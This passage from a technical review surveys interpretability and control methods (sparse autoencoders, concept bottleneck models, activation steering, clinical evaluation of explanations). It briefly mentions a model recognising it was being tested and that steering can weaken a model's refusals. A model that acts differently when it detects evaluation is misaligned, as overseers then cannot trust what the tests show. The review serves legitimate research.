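where the best achievable accuracy comes from a classifier trained on the profession without the shortcut. If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the best achievable is 90%, the score is 0.5. The testers use gender labels to choose the features, so the score measures repair and not whether anyone would have discovered the fault.

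Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, removed sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from language models that predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The models read discharge notes from intensive care and could learn from templates, separators and other formatting unrelated to the patient's health. Mu and Chen had a larger language model examine each SAE feature three times. They removed a feature only if the larger model classified it all three times as an artefact of formatting or of the removal of patients' names, and never linked it to mortality. They then fine-tuned the later layers on the resulting activations.

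In their main comparison, all eight combinations of model, layer and SAE type had a higher F1 score than ordinary fine-tuning at a fixed threshold. F1 combines the share of flagged patients who died with the share of deaths the model flagged. In the first combination, F1 rose from 0.260 to 0.296. A third type of SAE also raised F1 in all four settings they tried, but removing features at an earlier layer lowered it in two of four. When they instead chose the best threshold for each model on separate validation data, none of the eight combinations improved F1 by a statistically significant amount. Four of the eight did rank patients by risk significantly better. Much of the gain in F1 therefore came from predicted probabilities that were better placed relative to the fixed threshold, which is useful but might be achieved by a simpler method.

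Mu and Chen tried simply deleting the visible artefacts from the notes before training. In the first combination, this worked almost as well as removing features for ranking patients (0.855 compared with 0.858, where 0.5 is chance). It usually did worse in the other settings.

They also tested whether it matters which features are removed. Removing artefact features improved one of the models, while removing the same number of mortality-related features made it worse. This shows that not every removal of that size helps. But removing useful features was bound to hurt, so removing the same number of features that were neither artefacts nor related to mortality would better test whether the artefacts were responsible.

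It is unclear whether the repair works elsewhere. A second test used older notes, but they came from the same hospital, and the SAEs had been trained partly on notes from that collection. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Fine-tuning on corrected concepts

Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, use a CBM to generate new training examples from a model's mistakes. They started with a model for ultrasound images of the ovaries and mapped its activations into the space of BioMedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP. On top of this they built a CBM with 34 concepts, such as solid components and fluid in the abdomen. When the CBM gets an image wrong, the method does the following:

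1. It ranks the concepts by how strongly each one affects the score for the correct answer.
2. It sets the top concept to 0 or 1 and checks whether the prediction becomes correct. If it doesn't, the method tries all combinations for the top two, then the top three, and so on.
3. It adds the first successful set of concept values to the training data, with the correct answer, and fine-tunes only the last layer, f.

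Debugging a CBM, like correcting one while it is in use, involves changing a concept to see how this affects the answer. In debugging, however, the changes are used to retrain the model.

The invented melanoma classifier shows a weakness in this method. Suppose the mole in the photograph is harmless, and the ruler is the shortcut behind the wrong answer. The method tries streaks first because they have the largest weight. Setting streaks to 0 lowers the logit from 0.9 to −0.9, so the method stops and records streaks as the concept to correct. It never tests the ruler or checks whether the streaks are really there. A change that flips the answer shows what f responds to, but not which concept value was wrong. The method also keeps only new examples that f already classifies correctly.

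Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the second ultrasound test set from 0.740 to 0.753 and left accuracy on the first at 0.850. If the second set is the 644 images that Thapa and colleagues describe as coming from a different distribution, the gain is about eight more correct images. The exact gain is uncertain because no whole number of correct images out of 644 gives 0.740. An accuracy of 0.753 corresponds to 485 correct images, so if the earlier figure was rounded to 0.74 and then written with an extra zero, the gain could be 6 to 11 images.

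The importance of the eight-image gain depends on how many predictions changed. If fine-tuning corrected eight predictions and spoiled none, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it corrected 20 and spoiled 12, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Thapa and colleagues report neither these counts nor a margin of error. The model's score for ranking images stayed at 0.839, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly moved the threshold between the classes. Adjusting f's bias might therefore have achieved the same gain without concepts.

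On a set of 1,000 chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 57% to 59% and the average ranking score rose from 0.82 to 0.84, although ranking got worse for one of the five conditions. This is somewhat better evidence, but the same comparisons are missing. The paper also describes both the images used to create the corrections and the test images as "held-out", so it is unclear whether they were separate. If they overlapped, the model would have trained on answers from the test set.

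Researchers would need at least two controls to show that the concept corrections caused the gain. In the first, f would train for the same number of steps on the same images and correct answers, but with the original concept values. If accuracy rose as much, the extra training would explain the gain. In the second, the researchers would change the same number of randomly chosen concepts by similar amounts. If that worked equally well, the gain would not depend on which concepts they corrected. The targeted corrections would have to beat both controls over repeated runs, on images not used to create the corrections.

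## Control by correcting concepts and steering activations

A clinician who sees no streaks in the photograph can change the hypothetical melanoma classifier's value for streaks from 0.9 to 0. This removes the 1.8 that streaks contributed to the logit, which falls from 0.9 to −0.9, and the probability of melanoma falls from 0.71 to 0.29. The classifier is a CBM, so anyone with access to its concept values can overwrite them.

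An ordinary network has no labelled concept values to correct, but developers can steer it by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, while it runs. A correction succeeds if it makes the final answer right more often. Developers usually steer a model to make it do something it otherwise wouldn't, such as bring up a topic, so steering succeeds if that behaviour appears and little else changes.

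### Correcting concept values

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested corrections using a program instead of an expert. The program replaced predicted concept values with the true ones, and f recomputed the answer. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten clinical concepts reduced the typical error from just over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. On the bird photographs, the error also fell as the program corrected more attributes. Joint training produced the most accurate bird CBM before any corrections, but it made corrections less effective, probably because of leakage.

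The bird experiment makes corrections look better than they would be in practice. The labels list a species' usual attributes, so the program supplied the wing colour even when the photograph hid the wings. A person looking at the same photograph could not supply all of these values, and with enough of them, f can identify the species without the photograph.

An expert's time is expensive, so it matters which values they check first. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing. Each rule gives every concept a score, and the expert starts with the highest. Three of the rules are:

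- Uncertainty is 1/|c − 0.5|, which is highest when the concept's value c is close to 0.5.
- Contribution is the value times the derivative of the output with respect to it, ignoring the sign.
- Expected change is (1 − c)·D₀ + c·D₁. D₀ is the difference between the current prediction and the one f would make if the value were 0, and D₁ is the same for a value of 1. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

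The table applies these rules to the invented photograph.

| Rule | Streaks (0.9) | Blue veil (0.2) | Ruler (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Contribution | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Expected change | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.018 |

If the model predicts the wrong value for streaks and the clinician has time to check only one concept, ranking concepts by contribution or by expected change puts streaks first. Ranking by uncertainty puts streaks last, because the model was confident about them.

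On the bird data, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first, so confident mistakes were evidently not the main problem. On a collection of skin photographs, ordering by expected change worked best, but its advantage over a random order was smaller. The order also matters less when the expert corrects related attributes together, such as all the possible wing colours. Halving the error on the bird data then took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty. Correcting the largest errors first also worked very well in every experiment, but it requires already knowing the true values.

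### When the corrector is unsure or wrong

These experiments assume that the corrector is always right, but f responds the same way to a mistake. If the streaks are real and a clinician wrongly sets their value to 0, the logit falls by the same 1.8. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that trained bottlenecks that gained more from correct changes also lost more from incorrect ones. Making a model more responsive to its users therefore helps only if they judge the concepts well.

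Corrections improve accuracy only if the corrector is right more often than the model on the values they replace. Suppose g is right about streaks in 90% of photographs, but in only 60% of those where its value is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a clinician is right 80% of the time. Replacing every value would lower accuracy on streaks from 90% to 80%, while replacing only the uncertain ones would raise it. The uncertainty rule can therefore improve accuracy as well as save time, although the photographs where g is uncertain may also be harder for the clinician.

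A clinician who isn't sure could enter 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. In the example, this lowers the logit from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probability to 0.52, which reflects the doubt. But when f is trained independently on true labels, its training inputs are all zeros and ones, so a more complicated f might not respond sensibly to 0.5.

Correcting concepts can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to their meaning. The main test in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the value of every concept that the labels mark as present in an image. As a control, the paper repeats the test with shuffled labels, which raise the same number of values in each image but for the wrong concepts. Only a gain that disappears with shuffled labels depends on which concepts the corrector changed. Koh and colleagues' experiments would benefit from the same control. Even a real gain may leave a CBM less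 accurate than a black-box model that needs no corrections.

### How steering works and how to score it

The basic formula for steering is

a′ = a + αv,

where a is the activation, v is a direction of length 1 and α is the strength. With the earlier CAV, v = (0.6, 0.8), and an activation of (3, 1), a strength of 2 gives (4.2, 2.6). The concept's score v·a rises from 2.6 to 4.6, and the rest of the network runs on the new activation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a separate activation for each one, so developers usually add the vector at every token.

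The direction can be a CAV, a feature's column in an SAE's decoder, or the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. With an SAE, some researchers instead set the feature to a fixed value. Changing the feature's value from hⱼ to α adds (α − hⱼ)dⱼ to the activation, where dⱼ is the decoder column. Raising a feature to α therefore changes the activation more when hⱼ is small.

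A good evaluation measures whether the target appears, whether the output is still of good quality, and what else has changed. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, covered the first two. They had a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept (C), how relevant it is to the user's instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

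3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. A model that answers every question with "Golden Gate Bridge" repeated fifty times would score well on the concept and get 0 overall.

### AxBench and its aftermath

AxBench used 500 concepts and two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best using five instructions and measured the score on five others. They also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, as the chance that it scores a random passage with the concept higher than a random passage without it. The table shows averages over two layers of each model.

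| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

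Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept was the best way to steer it. Difference in means, which subtracts one average from another, beat the SAEs at both detection and steering, but its steering score was still poor, at 0.239 out of 2. Not every simple direction steered better than the SAEs, and linear probes were nearly the worst at steering despite being among the best detectors. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples made them much better detectors but didn't improve their steering.

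The comparison may have been unfair to SAEs because Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic descriptions of the SAEs' own features. They acknowledge that these descriptions are often shallow. If a feature's description is wrong, steering with that feature will fail to produce the described concept, even if the feature controls something else well.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these descriptions with labels from people. Users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and the paper gave a feature a tag if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. On several forums, SAEs with features chosen this way steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still less well than prompting.

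This narrows the gap less than it appears to, because the concepts were different. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags that appeared on at least 50 posts, and only the 50 best matches, which favoured common topics that a feature represents well. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on AxBench's. AxBench describes choosing a steering strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that it used one for all features while they chose one for each. The better evidence is a test in which Jørgensen and Hansen kept the original descriptions. The features their method selected still steered better than random ones, so some of the improvement comes from choosing better features.

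Better feature selection may improve steering further. The usual practice is to score features separately and steer with the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that some random subsets of the leading candidates worked better, because the highest-ranked features tend to resemble each other.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare 23 methods on the same two models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, the broadest comparison so far. Some newer steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's own score. One of them, A-PSR, learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength at each token. The table shows changes from unsteered Gemma-2-2B, on the same scales from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the overall score remained when instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

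| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but reduced relevance over four times as much. Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and safety. On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect. Neither SAE method improved the overall score by the 0.1 needed to be included in the comparison across languages. But the concepts again came from descriptions of SAE features, so Jørgensen and Hansen's objection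 still applies.

Both Gemma models date from 2024 and are small by today's standards. In AxBench, prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to almost 1.1 on the larger one, while the steering methods barely improved or got worse. If that trend continues, prompting's advantage will be larger on current models. Steering is still useful where prompting can't replace it. For example, Anthropic's researchers had good reason to subtract a vector rather than tell Claude Sonnet 4.5 to forget that it was in a test, since that instruction would have revealed the test.

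### Side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering a model towards one behaviour changes its other behaviours. They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, concision and refusal, and steered three open language models towards one of them at a time, at five strengths. Another model rated all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured the effect on each behaviour as the slope of its rating against steering strength.

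Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, while random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007. The side effects therefore come from the particular direction and not just from disturbing the activations. In many of them, the model became more elaborate or more terse, a pattern that explained about 64% of the variation.

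The overlap between two directions, which Nicolson recommends checking for CAVs, explained at most 23% of the variation in steering's side effects. One reason is that overlap is symmetric but side effects often aren't. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. Steering along a direction that barely overlaps with "refusal" can also weaken a model's refusals.

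Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how a change at one layer spreads to a later one, using only text from the unsteered model. For side effects flagged as large, they predicted the direction correctly in 68% to 78% of cases. These predictions could help a developer decide what to test, but they are wrong too often to replace testing. For a melanoma classifier, it would be safer to steer towards "streaks" and measure how every other concept on the checklist changes.

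### Intervention as a test of an explanation

Steering can also test an interpretability method. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) argues that if a feature really means "references to Paris", increasing it should produce more references to Paris. The paper puts four methods into a common form, in which each method turns activations into features, changes one feature and converts the result back into activations.

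The four methods were SAEs, linear probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies a language model's final layer to an earlier activation, so each of its features is one token in the vocabulary. The tuned lens does the same after adjusting the activation with a trained linear step. Converting features back into activations requires an inverse. An SAE's decoder serves as one, and Bhalla and colleagues calculated an approximate inverse for each of the two lenses.

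The experiments covered four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and ten topics such as coffee, snow and San Francisco. The 210 prompts were open-ended, like "Check out this haiku I wrote:", so a model could mention any of the topics without ignoring the prompt. The scores included how often the topic appeared and how much coherence the output lost. The experiments compared methods by how far each had moved the activation, because a given strength means different things in different methods.

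The logit lens generally succeeded most often. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that probes learn misleading correlations and that SAE features are often mislabeled. But the topics were all words or short phrases, which suits a method whose features are tokens. The logit lens would probably do worse on topics like "irregular streaks" or "sounds like an expert". All four methods tended to make the text less coherent, and simple prompting did better.

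### Models built to be steered

If interpretable features often fail to control a model, one solution is to select or train features for both interpretability and control. Kulkarni and colleagues began by measuring how often features failed to steer in their SAE on CLIP. To test a feature, they showed a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images using CLIP's activations. They set the feature to a high value and asked LLaVA to describe the image in one word. They counted the feature as steerable if that word was close in meaning to its label.

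Of the 65,536 features, 19% scored above average on both interpretability and steerability. Another 20% scored above average only on interpretability, 25% only on steerability, and 36% on neither. The exact shares depend on the cutoff, but a clear label was evidently a poor guide to whether a feature could be used for steering.

The hybrid SAE described earlier replaces the features with the lowest combined scores. In one LLaVA model, this raised the average steerability score from 0.198 to 0.261. Most of the increase comes from deleting low-scoring features, since the remaining features already averaged 0.263 and the new ones averaged 0.231. The increase therefore doesn't show that any feature became easier to steer. The new features are still useful because they scored above the original average and cover missing concepts. The main comparison was with an ordinary SAE, so it doesn't show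 whether the hybrid steers better than a prompt or a difference in means.

Control can improve when the interpretable part is kept outside the generator. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, tested two ways to control image generators. One passes the generator's activations through a bottleneck of named concepts, plus some unnamed values. The other leaves the generator unchanged and trains a separate concept detector. To add a smile to a face, this second method searches for a small change to the activation that makes the detector detect a smile. It succeeded 51.1% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the bottleneck, and produced better-quality images. But the detector can't explain why the generator produced the original face, because the generator doesn't use it.

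Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built concepts into a language model from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and writes by filling in masked tokens, one block of text at a time. An automatic system labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the final layer, the model divides its activation into three parts:

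activation = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

The model multiplies each concept's vector by that concept's value. The final layer is linear, so the logit of each possible word is the exact sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. The model learns the "unknown" concepts without labels, and they greatly outnumber the known ones, so the sum can include many terms that nobody has named. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

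To steer towards a concept, the developers add its vector to the activations at several layers. They choose the strength γ by setting

γ = τ / (largest increase that one unit of the vector causes in any word's logit),

where τ is the same for every concept. If one unit raises the most affected word's logit by 0.5 and τ is 5, then γ is 10. Without this step, the same strength would barely affect some concepts and overwhelm others.

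Subtracting a concept's vector to suppress the concept can also make other words more likely. Suppose that the vector for "academic publishing" raises the logit of "journal" by 2 and lowers that of "problem" by 1. Subtracting it lowers "journal" by 2 but also raises "problem" by 1, so the model might start writing about problems for no reason. Madsen and colleagues found this side effect, so they subtract only the positive contributions at the final layer, which would leave "problem" unchanged.

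They argue that Steerling is better suited to steering because the model itself uses these concept vectors, whereas other methods have to estimate a direction afterwards. The model does use them just before the final layer, where it adds up its concepts. It may not use them at the earlier layers where steering begins, because the design does not require those layers to represent a concept with the same vector. A test on AxBench's concepts, with prompting as a baseline, would show how much the design helps.

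### People who steer to test an idea

An analyst can also use steering to check a suspicion about a model. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, observed eight machine learning researchers and engineers doing this, seven of whom had never used steering. The participants examined CLIP with a tool that lists the SAE features contributing most to a prediction, with example images and short descriptions. At first they could only look. Then the tool gave them a slider for each feature, which changes its value to

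a′ = a(1 + m),

where m ranges from −1, which switches the feature off, to 1, which doubles it.

The eight participants had two faults to find. In the first, a word written on the picture overrode what the picture showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman in a picture changed the predicted job to one with lower status. All eight corrected the predictions in both tasks, with an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. Seven mainly switched off suspicious features, and only two tried strengthening the right ones.

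After steering, six participants said they trusted the explanations because they had seen the model respond, while earlier trust was based on how plausible the explanations looked. One said that if removing the feature for text corrects the answer, this proves the hypothesis. Five mentioned limits to such conclusions without being asked, and three worried that changing one feature might affect others.

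People can evidently steer a model to the right answer without understanding the model or the tool. One participant fixed the first fault after four attempts without recognising the fault or identifying the feature responsible. Only one of the eight participants understood how the slider changed the activation.

The study can't show that steering helps people find faults. Both faults were easy to see, everyone succeeded, and no group continued without sliders. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain the improvement in the second. Correcting one image is much easier than repairing a model. In a separate demonstration, the word "regular" written over a skin photograph made a medical version of CLIP misclassify a melanoma, and switching off a feature for text restored the right answer. A developer would still need to check how that change affects thousands of other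 photographs, including those without writing.

### Whether successful steering shows understanding

Suppose that a developer adds a direction labelled "streaks" to a melanoma classifier's activations and the melanoma logit rises. To conclude that the label correctly describes a concept the classifier uses, they need four premises:

1. The classifier responded as it would to more streaks.
2. The direction caused this response through streaks, and not through a side effect.
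3. The classifier also uses the direction on ordinary photographs.
4. The direction represents streaks, and not something that often appears with them.

The effect of steering is easier to check against the concept's label in a model that generates text or images than in a classifier. If steering towards "baseball" produces a poem about baseball, a reader can see that the two match. A melanoma classifier outputs only a number, which would rise in the same way if the direction represented rulers instead of the labelled concept. Judgements of generated text can still be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found responses about the right topic that AxBench's judge had given a concept score of 0.

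Side effects are common enough that a developer can't assume there were none. Comparing the result with random directions of the same length rules out that any disturbance would have worked, but it doesn't rule out that the direction changes both streaks and the blue veil. To detect that, the developer has to measure the other concepts.

Steering also gives little evidence about what the model does on ordinary inputs. The earlier classifier with a neuron that was always 0 responded strongly to steering along a direction it had never used, and a real network can respond the same way to strong steering. Bhalla and colleagues set the chosen feature's value relative to the largest one in the activation, so a strength above 1 makes it the largest, which may rarely happen in ordinary text. Removing the streaks direction from the activations for photographs that do show streaks is more informative.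 If the melanoma logit falls, and removing random directions of similar size does not lower it, the classifier was probably using something along that direction.

The direction may still not represent streaks alone. If most of the example photographs with streaks also contained rulers, it could represent both, and adding or removing it would still change the melanoma prediction as expected. More steering on the same photographs wouldn't separate the two. The developer needs photographs that show streaks but no rulers, and others that show rulers but no streaks, just as the translation model needed sentences about female doctors.

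Prompting was the best or nearly the best way to control the models in these comparisons, but it reveals nothing about their activations. Controlling a model well therefore doesn't require understanding it, and successful steering is useful evidence about a concept only when the developer has also checked the other three premises.

Someone can understand a concept and still fail to steer with it, because the best direction for detecting a concept may be a bad one for changing it, as with removing a shortcut. Suppose that one neuron's activation is the amount of streaks plus the brightness of the photograph, and a second neuron's is the brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the exact amount of streaks, so the best detector is the direction (1, −1). But when a mole has more streaks, only the first neuron changes, so steering should use (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1)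 would also lower the second neuron's activation, as if the photograph were darker. Something similar may explain why AxBench's linear probes were so bad at producing concepts despite detecting them so well.

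## Clinical relevance

Most of the methods described so far serve developers and auditors. Clinicians have different needs, and the term "clinically relevant explanation" can mean any of four things in a paper.

| Meaning | What would show it for a melanoma classifier |
|---|---|
| Medical criteria | The explanation refers to signs that dermatologists use, such as streaks |
| Clinicians' opinion | Dermatologists understand the explanation, or say they want it |
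| Diagnostic performance | Dermatologists diagnose more accurately with the explanation than with the prediction alone, or catch more of the classifier's errors |
| Patient benefit | Patients have fewer missed melanomas or fewer unnecessary biopsies |

An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail the next. Dermatologists may like an explanation that makes them worse at noticing errors. A tool that improves their answers in a test may not help patients if doctors would have removed the same moles without it. Testing the standards further down the table is also more expensive, which is probably why so many studies test only those near the top.

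### Concepts taken from medicine

In an early trial of TCAV, Kim and colleagues used signs that doctors look for in diabetic retinopathy. The most useful result was a mismatch between the model's use of these signs and the medical criteria.

TCAV treats a sign as present or absent, but many medical criteria are measurements. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, therefore replaced the linear classifier with a regression. For a measurement c, such as the area of the cell nuclei in an image, they look for the vector v that best fits

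c = v·a + error

over a set of example images, where a is the activation. Moving an activation along v then corresponds to a larger measurement. The quality of the fit is R², the share of the variation in the measurement that v·a accounts for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Their relevance score combines this with the sensitivity of the output along v:

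relevance = R² × (average sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities).

They then divide every score by the largest, ignoring its sign, so that the results lie between −1 and 1.

One test used a network that distinguishes tumours from healthy breast tissue. Pathologists grade such tissue partly by the size and appearance of the nuclei, so the test measured the area of the nuclei and three properties of their texture.

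| Measurement | TCAV score | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Uniformity | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation between neighbouring pixels | 0.01 | −1.00 |

Uneven texture raises the network's output for tumour, and a pathologist might also take it as evidence of one. The two scores conflict for nuclear area. Larger nuclei raised the output in only 34% of the images, but the average effect was positive, presumably because they raised it by a large amount in some images.

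The relevance score also has a weakness, because a tiny effect can score highly if it is consistent across images. Graziani and colleagues note that the score becomes infinite when every image has the same sensitivity. This happens for logits in the last layer.

Graziani and colleagues say their explanations agree with clinicians' guidelines. But they had dropped two other measurements, including how elongated the nuclei are, because the network did not represent those measurements well. Pathologists consider the shape of nuclei, so leaving it out makes the agreement look better than it was.

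A second test concerned retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of babies born early. Measurements of how wide, curved and twisted the blood vessels are fitted the network's activations well, with an R² of up to 0.81. However, its only input was a black-and-white map of the vessels that another network had drawn from the photographs, so it could hardly have used anything except the vessels' shape. The paper's subtitle refers to explaining decisions to physicians, but the paper leaves testing the explanations with users to future work.

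More recent work starts from the features a network has learned and checks which of them correspond to medical concepts. *MEDCONCEPT* (Haque, Sultan et al., 2026) trained SAEs on the activations of Merlin, a model that links abdominal CT scans to text, and named each feature after the closest entry in a list of medical terms. MedGemma, a medical language model, then used the radiologist's report on each scan to label each active concept as "aligned" (supported by the report), "unaligned" (not supported) or uncertain.

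For one collection of scans, the reports supported a median of 30% to 35% of the 25 most active concepts. For the other, they supported less than 10%, and more than 80% were unaligned. Haque and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the reports are written. Radiologists often leave out normal and secondary findings, so a feature that correctly responds to a healthy gallbladder may count as unaligned.

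The 30% to 35% agreement is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Reports on abdominal scans often mention the same organs, so a concept such as "liver" might match another patient's report just as well. Comparing each scan's concepts with another patient's report would show how much of the agreement is specific to the patient. The scores hardly changed when the researchers varied the randomness of MedGemma's answers, but its judgments could be consistent and still wrong. The researchers leave validation with clinicians to future work.

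### What agreement with a textbook shows

It is tempting to trust a prediction more when its explanation uses medical criteria. Suppose that a melanoma classifier is right 90% of the time, and that its explanation puts a sign from the 7-point checklist first for 95% of its correct predictions and 90% of its wrong ones. The chance that a prediction is right, given that a checklist sign comes first, is

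(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.905.

The textbook explanation raised the chance by half a percentage point. It would not raise the chance at all for a concept bottleneck model (CBM) whose only concepts are the checklist signs, because such a model can't give any other kind of explanation, even when it is wrong.

The advantage of medical criteria is that a clinician can check them against the patient's skin, but a busy dermatologist may not do so.

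A mismatch is also ambiguous. It may be a fault, like the ruler in the invented classifier, or a valid sign that no textbook lists. A gastroenterologist in the study by Storås and colleagues worried that doctors might lose trust in a correct model if its heatmap highlights details they would not have looked at.

An explanation's agreement with medical knowledge is also weak evidence that it is faithful to the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* makes the same point about explanations that look plausible, and found that only 17 of 387 studies reported evaluating their explanations rather than just presenting them.

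### What clinicians say

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviews studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. A search up to November 2025 returned 5,687 unique records, of which 51 qualified. Thirty-seven studies included heatmaps or other attributions to parts of the input, and only six included concept-based explanations. The median study had 10 clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because they automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk.

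The table shows what the studies found when they measured an outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference between methods | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

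Clinicians mostly like explanations, but their self-reports can be misleading. In one of the studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood an AI system's output. It is also strange to count greater trust as a positive result without knowing whether the trust was warranted.

The figure for diagnostic decisions is inflated. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 35 neurosurgeons grading brain tumours from MRI scans as an example of a positive effect. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the reviewers later state that the heatmap added no significant improvement.

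The review concludes that example-based and concept-based explanations look more promising than heatmaps. Its strongest evidence for example-based explanations is its largest study, which had 118 participants and compared heatmaps with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals are images altered so that the model's answer changes. But the participants were not medical experts, so the study can't show what clinicians prefer. For concept-based explanations, the review relies mainly on three studies, of obstetric ultrasound, prostate MRI and endoscopy.

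#### Obstetric ultrasound

Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, built a CBM that judges whether an ultrasound image is good enough for measuring a fetus. The model first outlines the anatomical structures, then scores properties such as symmetry, magnification and whether the measuring points are visible, and finally classifies the image from those scores. These concepts come from international guidelines on how to take such images. Because they describe the quality of the image rather than the health of the fetus, the person holding the probe can use the scores to see what to change, such as the magnification, which most explanations of a diagnosis don't make possible.

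The researchers recorded scans at two hospitals and ran the model on 100 of the recordings. They compared the frames it selected with those the operators had chosen. On average, the expert raters preferred the model's image in 22.8% of comparisons and the operator's in 24.5%, and saw no difference in the rest.

Ud Din and colleagues report that two experts checked the explanations on 120 images, and agreed with the model's outlines in 83.3% of cases and with its concept scores in 74.2%. Then 46 clinicians from six hospitals looked at sample images of good and poor quality. They rated the outlines as useful in 72.4% of cases and the concept scores in 75.0%.

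These are good results for understanding and opinion, from an unusually large group. But the experts judged about a quarter of the concept scores wrong, and the published ratings don't show whether clinicians also found those scores useful. Ud Din and colleagues list this study as one of only four in real or nearly real clinical use. The scans were real, but the clinicians rated usefulness from samples, and Bashir and colleagues did not test whether the feedback helps anyone take better images.

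#### Prostate MRI

In the prostate study, Hamm and colleagues (2023) tested interactive concept-based explanations with seven radiologists. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the explanations improved understanding, trust and the accuracy of PI-RADS scores, the standard ratings of how suspicious a prostate lesion looks.

The review contrasts this with two studies of heatmaps for finding prostate lesions, each with 10 radiologists. Heatmaps did not improve detection, and radiologists in one study rated them poorly, mainly because the heatmaps highlighted the wrong places. The review infers that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one.

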